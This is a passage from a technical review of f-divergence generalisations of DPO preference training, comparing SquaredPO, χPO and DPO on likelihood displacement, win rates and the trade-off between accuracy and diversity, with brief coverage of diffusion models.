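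Even with the generators as Pipano and colleagues write them, a minimum at 1 gives the preferred response little protection. It only changes the bound to u ≤ 1, so that response still cannot gain probability. The shape of f′ near zero matters much more. If β = 0.1 and the preferred response has a reward 1 below the best response outside the data, the restricted optimum gives the preferred response a ratio of 0.000017 with u log u and 0.000045 with u log u − u + 1, but 0.17 with SquaredPO's generator.

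### A falling winner isn't always a mistake

The full problem can also make a preferred response less likely. In the three-response example, people usually prefer B to A, but B's ratio at the reverse-KL optimum is 0.973 because C is better than both. With β = 0.1, the ratio would be about 0.0002.

Most of the winners in a dataset can lose probability at the optimum. Suppose both responses in each pair come from π_ref, their rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the response with the higher reward always wins. With β = 0.5, log u at the reverse-KL optimum is 2r − 2, so a response loses probability if its reward r is below 1. About 71% of the winners have rewards below 1.

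A fall in the winners' probabilities doesn't by itself mean that training has gone wrong. That depends on where the probability goes, which the loss doesn't control. At the full optimum it goes to better responses, but after training on a finite dataset it may go to responses that appear in none of the comparisons.

### The SquaredPO loss

With the slope (log u)/u, the f-DPO loss becomes

−log σ(β (log u_w)/u_w − β (log u_l)/u_l).

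Pipano and colleagues describe this as DPO with an adaptive penalty weight, β/u, which grows when a response becomes less likely. This explanation depends only on the loss, so the choice of c doesn't affect it. The gradient factor β u f″(u) is β(1 − log u)/u, which is β at u = 1 and 33β at u = 0.1. If a preferred response has lost most of its probability, training therefore pushes it back up strongly. (Above u = e the factor is negative, which is related to the multiple solutions described earlier.)

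The loss can still improve when both responses become less likely. With u_w = 1 and u_l = 0.5, the margin is 1.39β, and halving both ratios raises it to 4.16β. Displacement is probably limited because small changes are enough to fit the data. The next table shows how far one response's probability must move to fit a 75% preference if the other stays at its reference probability, with β = 0.01 as in Pipano and colleagues' experiments.

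| Loss | u_l needed if u_w = 1 | u_w needed if u_l = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| χPO | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 106 |
| SquaredPO | 1/32 | impossible |

For a 40-token summary, the DPO entry for u_l means dividing the probability of every token by about 16. SquaredPO can fit the same preference by making the rejected response 32 times less likely, and χPO can fit it by making the preferred response 106 times more likely. DPO and SquaredPO have equal penalty strength near the reference policy, but at the same β they change the response probabilities by very different amounts.

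In their code, Pipano and colleagues cap the factor 1/u at e^50 to avoid overflow. When u < e^−50, where the cap applies, the implicit reward is linear in log u, so it still falls to −∞ as u → 0 and the modified generator remains DPO-inducing.

### Experiments with SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries of 512 validation posts with the starting model's. The table gives the trained model's win rates in percent.

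| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

DPO gets much worse with longer training, χPO gets slightly worse, and SquaredPO stays about the same. But even the best result in the table, DPO after one epoch, is less than two points above the 50% that an unchanged model would score. SquaredPO may therefore stay at 51% because it protects a real improvement or because it hardly changes the model.

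Pipano and colleagues took β and the learning rate from common DPO practice without tuning them for SquaredPO, and they suggest that tuning might improve its first-epoch result. But β = 0.01 is also a poor choice for four epochs of DPO, because it lets the policy change so much. As in the earlier χPO experiments, some of the difference may come simply from staying closer to the reference.

The χPO column agrees with the earlier finding of Huang and colleagues that χPO degrades less than DPO does over long training. This is a useful check because a different group obtained the column with a larger model.

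On general benchmarks, the three methods are nearly tied after one epoch. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a strong baseline's answers, the length-corrected win rates are 29.2% for SquaredPO, 29.3% for χPO and 29.6% for DPO. On MT-Bench, which has 80 multi-turn questions, the scores out of 10 are 7.92, 7.90 and 7.93, in the same order.

The evidence on displacement is stronger. Pipano and colleagues computed log u for all 92,900 preferred summaries in the training data. The average fell under both DPO and SquaredPO, but much further under DPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the summaries that had lost probability after the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. A second experiment used a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, and a different dataset, UltraFeedback. The figures there were 35.6% under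 DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

These measurements fit both the adaptive-weight explanation and the one based on the minimum of f. They cover only DPO and SquaredPO, so they don't test the prediction that χPO falls in between. Forward KL would be a good test case, because its factor β/u also grows as a response becomes less likely, but its usual generator, −log u, has no minimum.

### Earlier experiments: accuracy and diversity

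Wang and colleagues ran the first f-DPO experiments in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a very small model by current standards, to write positive film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. For each divergence, they compared f-DPO at β = 0.1 with PPO at four penalty weights. f-DPO reached higher rewards at the same divergence from the reference, although PPO trained directly on the true reward. Output was least varied with reverse KL, most varied with forward KL, and in between with Jensen–Shannon.

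PPO did better when Wang and colleagues optimized the forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty separately instead of including it in the reward. If their code used the penalty formulas in the appendix, the wide range of the penalty values is a plausible cause of the instability described earlier. Those formulas, unlike the one in the main text, average to the intended divergences, so the instability may not come from a wrong formula.

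Wang and colleagues then trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. To measure diversity, they sampled 25 responses per test prompt.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Alpha, α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
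| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Alpha, α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

(Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap, so lower values mean more diversity. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are different from each other.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence trades accuracy against diversity. The broad pattern supports this, but the small differences don't mean much. All six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, and reverse KL beats Jensen–Shannon by one pair. The two are also hard to distinguish by diversity. At sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4, Jensen–Shannon has a slightly higher Self-BLEU than reverse KL.

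An accuracy of 54.30% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so the forward-KL model learned little about which answers people prefer. A model that learns little probably keeps most of its original diversity. Wang and colleagues don't report the starting model's diversity, so we can't tell how much of forward KL's advantage comes from the penalty itself.

The ranking of the divergences depends on how the models are evaluated. When GPT-4 compared the trained models on MT-Bench questions, Jensen–Shannon beat reverse KL, even though Jensen–Shannon had slightly lower accuracy. It also beat the alpha penalty, which did slightly better than forward KL. f-DPO did about as well as PPO or better. But the answers were often poor. f-DPO won one comparison with an answer about molecular biology that keeps repeating the same sentence.

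Wang and colleagues also studied calibration, which measures how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They prove that the divergence between two policies bounds the difference in their expected calibration errors. For KL divergence, the bound is 2√(2 KL). Since calibration error can't exceed 1, this bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below 1/8. In their experiments, calibration error grew during training, but it grew less when β was larger.

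### Image models

The same loss can train text-to-image diffusion models. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step, so the ratio u compares the probabilities of a whole sequence of steps under the trained and reference models. In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024) derive the f-DPO loss for this case from the same conditions on f′ that Wang and colleagues use.

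One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion V1.5 with several divergences, building on an existing method that collects preferences at each denoising step, and tested the models on prompts from the HPS-V2 benchmark. The model trained with Jensen–Shannon divergence scored highest on agreement with human preferences. It also best balanced that agreement with matching the prompt and producing varied images.

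This is some evidence that Jensen–Shannon is a good choice outside language too. But if all the runs used the same β, the weaker Jensen–Shannon penalty may explain part of the result.

Sun and colleagues also assume that training raises u_w above 1 and lowers u_l below 1, but in the language-model experiments of Pipano and colleagues, u_w typically fell below 1 too.

### Whether training reaches the derived optimum

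None of these experiments directly tests whether the trained policy maximizes the penalized reward. Win rates and diversity scores can improve or worsen even if the policy is not close to the optimum.

When the true reward is known, researchers can test directly whether a trained policy is near the optimum. At the optimum for a DPO-inducing penalty, r(y) − β f′(u) has the same value, λ(x), for every response to a prompt. Researchers could generate comparisons from a known reward with the Bradley–Terry model, train on them, and compute this quantity for a few hundred new responses per prompt. If it varies nearly as much as the rewards do, the policy is far from the optimum. The film-review task would suit this test because its classifier gives a reward for any text.

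The results in the Anthropic HH table suggest that some runs ended far from the optimum. For every penalty in the table, f′(u) at the optimal policy ranks responses in the same order as their rewards. If every run had reached its optimum for the same reward, their accuracies would be equal, apart from ties. The gap between 67% and 54% must therefore come from the limited data, the model or the optimizer. The very large forward-KL gradients described earlier are one possible cause.

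The DPO runs on TL;DR hadn't settled either. Nearly all the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch were still losing it in the fourth. At β = 0.01, two responses whose rewards differ by 1 have optimal ratios that differ by a factor of about 3 × 10⁴³. After a single epoch the policy is still far from such ratios, so the learning rate and the length of training limit how far it moves at least as much as the KL penalty does.
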